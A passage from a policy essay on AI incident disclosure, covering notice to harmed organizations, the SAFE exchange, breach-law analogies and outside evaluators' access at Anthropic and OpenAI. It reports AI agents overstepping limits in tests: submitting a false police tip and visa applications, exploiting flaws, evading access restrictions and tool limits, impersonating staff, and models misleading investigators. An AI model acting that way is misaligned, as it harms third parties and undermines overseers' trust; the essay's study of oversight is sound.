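| Mines became safer when owners had to inform investors | Public shareholders and citations in a standard form | For developers with public shareholders, if someone independent grades the incidents |
| Identity theft fell when companies had to notify regulators | Officials able to act, or victims able to protect themselves | Probably, if the agency has the staff and power to investigate |
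| Few customers left after a breach | Customers who did not blame the store, or did not care enough to switch | Very likely, since severity is harder to judge |
| Surgeons and power companies improved their figures by avoiding or moving bad cases | Control over what the figures counted | Very likely, and perhaps more strongly |

Investors could react to a danger order at a mine without knowing anything about mining, because an inspector had already judged the danger to be imminent. They would find it much harder to interpret a report that an AI agent left notes for another agent. A short public grade from an independent investigator would help both investors and customers.

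Avoiding bad cases is the behavior most likely to carry over to AI, because developers choose which tests to run, how closely to monitor them and what to call an incident. Publishing self-reported near misses under a company's name is therefore risky, at least until someone can check how thoroughly each company looks for them. The risk is smaller for incidents that an auditor or a victim discovers, since the company could not have kept them out of the news by staying silent. In the earlier model, naming a company deters reporting if the company disclosed the incident itself but encourages reporting if someone else found it.

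## What affected organizations and other developers are told

An organization harmed by another company's AI has a claim to information about the incident, whether or not publicity makes developers safer. It must contain the damage, warn its users and decide whether to seek redress, and it may not be able to start until someone tells it what happened. The public can usually wait for a fuller account, but a company whose passwords an AI agent has copied needs to know right away, because the passwords work until someone changes them.

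### What a harmed organization needs first

A developer can usually take the most urgent facts straight from its logs, before it understands why the agent misbehaved. A reasonable order would be:

| What the developer knows | What the harmed organization can do with it | When to send it |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent was active, and whether it has stopped | Search its own logs for the right period | At once |
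| Which systems, accounts and forms the agent touched | Isolate or repair them | At once |
| Which credentials and data the agent took or changed, and where it put any copies | Replace credentials, restore records, warn users | At once, even if incomplete |
| Which flaw let the agent in | Close it | As soon as the developer knows |
| What instructions the agent had, and which safeguards failed | Judge whether it could happen again; support a legal claim | After an investigation |
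| How the company built and trained the model | Little, unless the case goes to court | Later, if at all |

The developer should not demand secrecy in exchange for the urgent facts, because the affected organization has to pass some of them on to its users. But the developer can reasonably ask it not to disclose an unfixed flaw in somebody else's software.

Redress is harder to get because the affected organization would be seeking it from the company that holds the evidence. In the earlier model of the decision to report, much of a company's loss comes from lawsuits, and the victim is the most likely plaintiff. Telling the victim can therefore cost a company nearly as much as telling everyone. A company that cared only about cost would be much more willing to notify victims who had already noticed the intrusion than those who had not. The victims who most depend on being told are therefore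 the least likely to be told voluntarily, which is a strong argument for making notice compulsory.

Such a duty need not require the developer to admit fault. The developer could send the urgent facts immediately and preserve its logs, and a court could decide later whether the victim may see the logs.

### The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October

Hugging Face discovered the July break-in by itself, but the Philadelphia police did not know about their incident until Anthropic told them. On July 18, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks for randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote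 "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields blank.

The visa applications on the State Department's live website went unnoticed for even longer. Some of the dates below come from *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

| | Philadelphia police | State Department |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One false tip on July 18 | One visa application in May, 19 in August |
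| Anthropic finds it | Late September | Late September |
| Anthropic tells the organization | October 7 | October 8 |
| Anthropic publishes its report | October 9 | October 9 |

The police waited 81 days for an explanation. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports their complaint that nobody informed them for months. If "late September" means after the 20th, Anthropic found the tip 65 to 74 days into that wait, and the police waited another 7 to 16 days after that. If Anthropic had caught the visa application in May, it might have prevented the 19 in August.

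A week or more is still a long time to take to pass on such a simple fact. Anthropic may have wanted to find every affected organization before it contacted any of them, but the police did not need to know about the State Department to search their own records. Once notified, the police found the tip and established that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The State Department could likewise say that it had processed none of the applications. Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal impact, but it needed the organizations' records to be sure, because only the police would have known if a detective had followed up the tip.

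The department's statement, as Fortune quotes it, focuses on prevention. The department says that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families," and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to the police.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) did not name any of the organizations, partly because they had asked not to be named and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also gave less detail about each case for this reason. The names came out almost immediately. The police issued their own statement, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* covered on the day of Anthropic's report. The New York Times identified the State Department through two sources, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. An organization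 should be able to decide whether the developer names it, but it cannot count on staying anonymous, so it needs time to prepare before the news breaks. Here the police had two days and the State Department had one.

The other incidents in the report help show when a developer should notify someone. In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. The server's owner needs to know, because a criminal could find the same flaw. In others, Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and the owner may want to fix the restriction or ask for payment. Claude also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool, but those services probably had nothing to fix. A sensible rule would require notice whenever the recipient might have something to fix, undo or claim, which would spare website owners many useless messages.

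The White House wanted Anthropic to do more than notify the affected organizations. In a statement reproduced by Curi and colleagues, it said Anthropic should give the organizations and the public "immediate and full transparency" and provide "remediation services" to the organizations and any Americans it had harmed. The White House did not explain what remediation would mean for a police department that had lost some staff time because of a tip it never read.

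### When an outside tester ran the agents

Developers often hire other companies to test their models, so the company whose mistake let an agent act outside a test may not be the one that built it. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff. The agents were in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether models behave as intended) that involved a company called Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI reported that the agents had accessed no private data.

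The affected organization can better address that last point because it can check its own records. Trajectory Labs can better explain what instructions the agents had, which models they ran on and whether they tried the same thing on other websites. Readers therefore learn more from an account by each side than from a longer account by either. They can also compare the two accounts on overlapping details, such as the times of the visits and the pages the agents requested. Such a comparison revealed the discrepancy over how agents got into Hugging Face.

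One testing company's mistakes can also affect several developers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same partner. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. According to The Record, OpenAI acknowledged that a similar mistake by the testing company Irregular let an OpenAI model compromise a real website with the same name as the intended target. An Irregular spokesperson said the incidents at the company involved no sandbox escape and no "sophisticated cyber action." The Record found this hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the "extensive lengths" to which one agent went.

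SB 53 requires frontier developers to report incidents, so a testing company could discover one first and have no duty under that law to tell anyone. Data-breach law has already dealt with a similar problem.

### Lessons from breach notices and software flaws

Breach laws in the United States and Europe generally require the organization that held the data, not the intruder, to give notice of a breach, because a criminal would ignore the requirement. Unlike most intruders, an AI developer whose agents break in by accident has detailed logs, a legal department and a way to contact the victim.

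This gap can leave people uninformed, because the victim's own duties begin only when it learns of the breach. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organization must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to individuals is high, it must also tell them without undue delay. If the developer doesn't tell the victim and the victim doesn't notice the breach, the 72 hours never start, and nobody tells the people whose data the agent copied.

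The same regulation requires a company that processes data on another's behalf to report a breach to that company without undue delay. California requires a business that holds data it does not own to notify the owner immediately after discovering a breach. An equivalent rule for AI would require a testing company to alert the developer as soon as it discovered an incident. The rule could also require whichever company first identified the victim to send the victim the urgent facts, even if the two companies were still arguing over responsibility.

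An early public warning about a software flaw could help attackers more than users, so security researchers use coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw privately tells the software's maker, who confirms it and prepares a fix. After a set time the finder publishes, whether or not the fix is ready. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which acts as an intermediary, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, allows 90. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. Since 2025 it has also announced, about a week after each report, which product has a flaw and when the deadline falls, without describing the flaw.

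This procedure suits the software flaws that AI agents exploit better than it suits the agents' behavior. A software maker can say when a fix is ready, but Anthropic said it was changing its training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior," which has no obvious completion date. The deadline also works because the finder is an outsider who will publish anyway. A developer that discovers its own model's misbehavior would set its own deadline and could extend it. A harmed organization can act as the finder by telling the developer when it intends to publish its own account. Organizations that have not noticed the intrusion cannot do this, so they need someone else to enforce a deadline.

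### The SAFE proposal

On August 4, 2026, an industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system with several such deadlines. Companies would join voluntarily, report incidents to it in confidence, and receive recommendations based on what had gone wrong elsewhere. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face helped write the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), so a victim of the best-known incident had a say in it.

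According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report any incident in which an AI system accessed or exploited another organization's system without authorization, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a company would still have to report an incident that might be explained by a model's belief that it was in a simulation. These rules would cover Anthropic's four break-ins.

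Axios and Cybersecurity Dive between them describe five steps:

1. The member notifies affected organizations as soon as possible.
2. It tells customers within 72 hours if there has been a credible exposure of data.
3. It sends the exchange a first, confidential report within four business days.
4. It publishes a preliminary factual report within 30 days, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints.
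5. It provides an update on its repairs within 90 days.

The order is right, because the people who can limit the damage hear first. But the first step is the only one without a fixed time limit. "As soon as possible" could mean within the hour or after legal review, and an organization that is not the member's customer has nothing firmer to rely on. A limit of, say, 24 hours after the member identifies the organization would be easy to check and leave enough time to send the urgent facts.

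If Anthropic had belonged to SAFE during the October incidents and the deadlines ran from discovery, its first report to the exchange would have been due by October 6 at the latest, the day before it contacted the police. It is less clear that the false tip would have qualified. The White House referred to "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of systems, but a company could argue that anyone is allowed to fill in a public form.

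SAFE's members would also preserve evidence, including the agent's instructions, its actions and the credentials it used. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder because it captures everything the agent does. These records could help a victim seek redress only if the victim, or a court acting for it, could obtain them.

### Who decides what SAFE publishes

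In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former official of the UN Development Programme, welcomes the SAFE proposal but objects to how much it leaves to the companies. Accascina once flew through the edge of restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction, and reported it to NASA's aviation reporting system. Accascina argues that NASA could be trusted with the report because it is public, cannot punish pilots, and has no commercial interest in the result. SAFE has no comparable body, since participating organizations would run it and governments could attend only as "non-controlling observers."

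Accascina proposes the default "reports confidential, lessons public." Exceptions would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct mistakes and point out specific dangers, but it would not be the sole judge of whether publication is safe. Otherwise, it could present embarrassment or commercial inconvenience as a safety concern. This is a realistic worry, because under the fourth step of the draft, a company facing a lawsuit could cite "legal constraints" for years.

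A voluntary exchange needs members, and a company that loses control over publication may decide not to join. SAFE already had trouble with membership in August, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance, according to Cybersecurity Dive. SAFE also offers no safe harbor. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback," but Soriano was describing companies that wanted to take part.

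Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, argued that SAFE could not offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get by reporting to NASA, and that it would have nothing like air traffic control to spot violations that nobody reports. Accascina called this a "very good point" and answered that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record where none exists.

That modest benefit probably wouldn't persuade a company with something serious to hide to join, but giving companies a veto over publication wouldn't solve the problem either. The exchange could keep a company's name and raw report confidential while letting an independent reviewer decide which general lessons to release. A warning that some test environments have an open internet connection would do its source little harm if it didn't identify whose environment it was. If a lesson could only have come from one incident,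 the company would have more reason to object, and the reviewer should then hear from the harmed organization as well.

### Warning rival developers

Other developers want to know early why the containment failed, because theirs may fail in the same way. They have little use for the facts a victim needs urgently, such as which credentials were stolen and which organization lost them.

Some organizations that Claude models broke into might never have heard from Anthropic if OpenAI had not announced its own incident on July 21. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company responded to the announcement by reviewing records of its own tests. Within nine days it had reported break-ins at three organizations and urged other laboratories to do similar reviews. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set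 from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator, and it included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. By September 9 it had notified everyone affected.

This warning was public, but a private one could have had the same effect. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, already had its information-sharing agreement. Using it once OpenAI understood the breach could have saved little time, because OpenAI announced its role a day later. A better opportunity came in late May, when OpenAI staff saw agents accessing the internet against the rules. A short message then might have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests two months sooner.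 But OpenAI's staff did not treat these early signs as urgent even inside the company, so they probably would not have thought to alert a competitor. A sharing agreement is of limited use unless it lists the kinds of events members must share, including ones that look minor.

The risk of sharing also depends on what a company shares. In Ding's model, described earlier, a laboratory that reveals a dangerous capability may spur a rival to speed up. The Forum's members are rivals, and a promise to use the information only for safety is hard to enforce once their researchers have read it. A misconfigured test environment, however, reveals almost nothing about how advanced a model is. Developers could therefore start with containment failures, which are the least risky to share and which let a rival check for the same mistake within days.

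Suppliers could spread such warnings faster than developers could. A testing company that discovers an open connection knows which of its customers use the same setup and can write to all of them that day. Irregular told The Record it was preparing a white paper on running tests securely, which should help in the longer term, but a customer with an agent already running needs a one-line warning first. Contracts between developers and testing companies could require these warnings and exempt them from confidentiality clauses.

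The Forum's exchange reaches its members. The SAFE proposal has attracted a much wider range of companies, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among its backers in August. A company that wanted to warn everyone might therefore have to report the same incident several times. FLARE-AI routes a single report to several recipients, which would especially help a small organization that does not know whom to contact. The recipients should not all get the same document, though. The victim needs the dates, accounts and credentials, but passing those details to rival developers would add to the harm. A form with separate fields for the urgent facts, the cause and the reporter's identity would let the system send each recipient the parts it can use.

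## What researchers and outside evaluators can see

Explaining why an agent misbehaved may require access to thousands of transcripts, the training records and the people who made the decisions, while a harmed organization may need only a few lines from the developer's logs. Two groups of outsiders investigate why agents misbehave. Outside evaluators work under contract with a company, which lets them see a great deal but lets the company set the terms. Independent researchers don't need a company's consent, but they have to rely on public material unless a law gives them access to more.

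### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, Anthropic could block an evaluator's review altogether. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August risk report under those terms. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

The veto still made such reviews less informative. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, four of them unfavorable, and the company blocks two of those four. The public sees eight reviews, only a quarter of them unfavorable, and each could truthfully carry a note that the company removed nothing from it.

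On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms for METR. Six METR evaluators now have access comparable to an employee's (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026) and work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic is also in early discussions about possibly being evaluated by Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into.

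OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organizations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Otherwise the arrangements differ a good deal:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will publish two reports. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.
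- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and will set its own priorities within the agreed access.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire**, a company that analyzes the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

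Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. The agreements fall short of that. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That description seems fair, since the main readers of Goodfire's findings are the people whose models it examines.

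Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff members and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce's staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and they may not publish any results about it.

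That last restriction withholds the information that outsiders are least able to get elsewhere. If the internal model were found to deceive its testers, the public would not see that result. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over redactions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it is not a public authority, and the published terms do not require it to tell anyone else.

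This kind of access produces results that outsiders could not have reached. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which one or two evaluators spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its own agents. The evaluators found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. Evaluators can also become targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company therefore has a legitimate reason to limit what leaves its premises, but that does not by itself justify limiting what evaluators may read there.

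### What employees may tell an evaluator

Records often show what a company decided but not what its staff considered and rejected, so evaluators need to talk to employees. Under the terms of Apollo's agreement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

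The rule prevents one engineer's mistaken remark from being published as fact. It also lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish anything that people remember but nobody wrote down. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a colleague had argued for stopping a test and been overruled. Without a message or minutes to confirm it, Apollo could publish this only with OpenAI's agreement. The right to report a refusal helps, because readers would at least know that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

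Employees also have to feel safe talking. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

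The two accounts do not entirely contradict each other. Talking to METR could have been part of Korbak's job, and OpenAI could still have thought that particular messages broke its rules. Outsiders cannot settle the question without seeing the messages and the policy. The effect on the remaining staff may be the same whoever is right, because an engineer who cannot tell in advance which remarks to an evaluator will break the rules has good reason to say very little.

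SB 53's whistleblower protections offer such an engineer limited help because they do not list private evaluators among the people whom employees may tell. An access agreement could fill this gap by letting staff discuss anything within the scope of the assessment and making the evaluator responsible for keeping it confidential. The company could still discipline someone who shared material outside that scope.

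### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, METR published the hardest test of these arrangements so far, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup matters because a company whose models help build their successors could develop models faster than anyone can check them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with its researchers from August 12 to October 29. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

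In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR warns in the opening summary that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Some were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

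The redaction right for this assessment covered any non-public information, which is hard to reconcile with the narrow redactions Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. METR's work had begun in August, so the assessment may not be a fair test of the new terms. But it shows how much information a company can remove from an assessment while leaving the conclusion unchanged.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's public August risk report, in which Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR could read, had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor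 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two."

The public wording was accurate as a central estimate, but it left out that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report gave readers little reason to suspect this. METR, an outsider with access to both versions, corrected a misleading impression.

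Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's review had made the question public, but the timing does not establish that the review prompted the announcement.

### What a reader can check without the evidence

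Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that readers will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should have to rely as little as possible on their judgment on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence lets other companies copy a safety method, lets scientists outside the industry contribute, and exposes evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the company.

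Readers of the November assessment need a lot of the second kind of trust. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." The evidence left public was not a representative sample. According to Brinsa's account, Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence, and it concerns personal productivity, not how fast the company's models improve.

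Readers who can't see the redacted evidence can still learn something about the speed-up from the benchmark results. METR's main analysis found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The METR team, which had also seen the redacted evidence, said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The two ranges measure different things, but they are similarly wide, so the redacted evidence may not have narrowed the estimate of the speed-up by much. It probably mattered more to METR's view of the cause. The team attributed roughly 80% of the October increase to AI, and outsiders have little evidence to test that figure against.

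Readers who see only a reviewer's conclusion can miss problems with the evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. The argument rested partly on a staff survey. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no," and it criticized the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR thought the report's evidence inadequate but still accepted the conclusion, partly because its own tests had since shown that the model could not do research in key fields.

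Evidence about why research has sped up may help a rival speed up its own, so Anthropic's reason for redacting it is at least plausible. That reason is much weaker for incidents, because an account of what an agent did on somebody else's server seldom shows how to build a better model. Cotra believes that someone who reads the Hugging Face investigation carefully can interpret it about as well as its authors can, even though they withheld their prompts and code.

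Evaluators can also judge the redactions, because they see the text with and without them. METR (2025) did this for an earlier Anthropic report and found the redactions justified on balance. In November, according to Brinsa, it recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. Readers would learn more from an explicit verdict on each group of redactions, and from a second evaluator with the same access. If two teams examined the hidden evidence separately and one arrived at 1.3 while the other arrived at 3, readers would know how much the result depended on judgment.

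The second team would need to be a different sort of organization. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority.

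Gyges wrote in September, before METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold. That disagreement is evidence against the idea that METR only tells Anthropic what it wants to hear. The complaint about revocable access still applies, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle in cases that readers will never see.

### Researchers who need no company's consent

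In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. They could run the models on their own machines, so they did not need a developer's approval to do the experiment or publish it. Independent researchers cannot see inside a company, but they can test commercial models through ordinary accounts, study published incident reports and search public collections, as aviation researchers do with NASA's de-identified pilot reports.

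Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers that kind of access to social networks, search engines and other platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A public authority decides who gets in. The procedure has four steps:

1. A researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and explains what data the project needs and why.
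2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base vets the application. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. The research must concern risks to society in the EU, or how well platforms reduce them, and the applicants must commit to publishing the results free of charge.
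3. The regulator sends the company a reasoned request. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the ground that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.
4. The company provides the data in the way the regulator specifies. For sensitive data this can be a secure environment, in which researchers run their analysis without taking copies away.

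The regulator can end researchers' access if they stop meeting the conditions, but only after hearing their side. Article 40 gives rejected applicants no special appeal, so they would have to challenge the decision under national law.

Vetted access has a short record because the detailed rules took effect only on October 29, 2025, more than two years after the first large platforms came under the Act. Researchers have had little time to apply, obtain data and publish a study. A legal right to data also does not guarantee that a company will cooperate quickly. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data that is already public, which the simpler part of Article 40 covers.

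The table compares the position of different outsiders.

| Outsider | Who chooses them | What they see | What they may publish | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Internal systems and records, much as an employee would | Conclusions, and whatever evidence survives redaction | Anthropic, by ending access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; staff remarks only if OpenAI attests to them or Apollo confirms them | OpenAI, by refusing access or redacting |
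| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Results on released models only | OpenAI, by refusing access or redacting |
| Vetted researcher under Article 40 | A national regulator | The platform data named in the request | The results, without confidential data | The regulator |
| Researcher using public material | Nobody | Released models and published reports | Anything lawful | Nobody, though a company can close an account |

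### Opening incident reports to vetted researchers

Article 40 does not give researchers access to the incident reports that frontier developers send to governments. It might require a developer whose chatbot had enough users to open some of its own records, but the AI Act's confidentiality rule would still cover the reports held by the AI Office. In California, SB 53 lists the officials who may receive a report, and researchers are not among them. The EU and California would probably each need a new rule to give researchers access.

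The procedure would suit incident reports fairly well. The company could object that a passage was too sensitive, but someone else would decide. Under the evaluators' contracts, the company usually makes the first decision and often the final one. Researchers could look for shared weaknesses that the agency had missed and, if they had access to the preserved logs, check how candid the reports were.

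Because there are so few developers, removing company names would do little to protect them. Protection would have to come from the secure environment and from penalties for leaking. Requiring affiliation with a research organization would also exclude journalists and unaffiliated experts, who asked many of the useful questions after the Hugging Face breach.

A separate body, such as a national research council or statistics office, would be better at vetting applicants than the agency that holds the reports. The agency knows what the reports contain, but it would be choosing the people most likely to discover what it had overlooked. American road safety officials, for example, would have had a strong motive to find fault with an application to study their data on the General Motors ignition switch. The agency could still advise on security risks without having the final say.

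Vetted researchers would still see only the incidents that somebody reported. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue against depending on developers for many of those reports, because a company that releases a model for anyone to download can no longer observe what the model does. By early 2026, hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools were in circulation, and half of the downloaded ones were designed to run without a restricted environment. New York's RAISE Act defines the models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it controls, and they would extend reporting to everyone in the supply chain.

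The argument for independent reports is strong when the model is downloadable. If a small business runs an agent on such a model and the agent damages a customer's records, the developer may never hear of it, and so couldn't report it even if required to. The argument is weaker for a breach like the one in July, where OpenAI held most of the evidence. Independent reports would therefore be most useful alongside developers' reports, and an agency that received both could look for incidents that appeared in only one set.

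Matias and Zhang raise two further problems that even full access would not solve. Reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and researchers have no reliable way to prevent this, so even a complete transcript may contain a model's false account of what it was doing. There are also no agreed standards for what an incident report or a later analysis should contain, so reports from different sources are hard to compare.

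They add that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They propose shared infrastructure to make reporting cheaper, and strict standards for documenting and reducing conflicts of interest. Those standards would also matter for vetting, because AI researchers often depend on developers for computing power, funding or their next job. A rule that excluded everyone with a connection might leave few people able to understand the reports. Applicants could instead disclose their connections, and the vetting body could withhold reports by any company they depend on.

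## What the public can see, and who decides what is withheld

Most people will never qualify as vetted researchers, so they see only what companies and agencies publish. They have a claim to see more because they bear risks they did not choose. In July, Hugging Face told its users to replace their access tokens because of a test they had never heard of, at a company many of them had no dealings with.

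The public also votes on the rules. Californians can argue about whether SB 53's reporting threshold is too high partly because two companies published enough about the breach for outsiders to doubt that it qualified. Arnold and Llerena add that real incidents can help resolve political disagreements about AI as well as factual ones. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* points out that company documents in government files also show how well officials do their jobs. People need to see what an agency knew to judge whether it should have acted.

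Some members of the public know more than officials do, as their questions about the Hugging Face breach showed, but they can ask only about published facts. Voters need to know what happened, what warnings the company had and how officials responded, but their claim to information doesn't extend to details such as the commands an agent ran.

Arnold and Llerena also note that as long as reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. A minimum reporting requirement for every developer would reduce that disadvantage.

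### Reasons for withholding, and when they run out

A good reason for withholding usually covers only part of a document, and most such reasons expire.

| Reason | Part of the document it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technical detail | Instructions, prompts or results that would help someone build a weapon or repeat an attack | Possibly for good, though it may weaken as defenses improve |
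| Security weakness | The flaw and the systems that have it | Until the owners have fixed it |
| Trade secret | Training methods, unreleased designs, some internal measurements | While rivals could still profit from it |
| Privacy | Names, messages and account details | Often for decades, but removing them rarely spoils the lesson |
| Open investigation | Witness statements and leads | Until investigators have secured the evidence or closed the case |
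| Embarrassment | Nothing | It never justifies secrecy |

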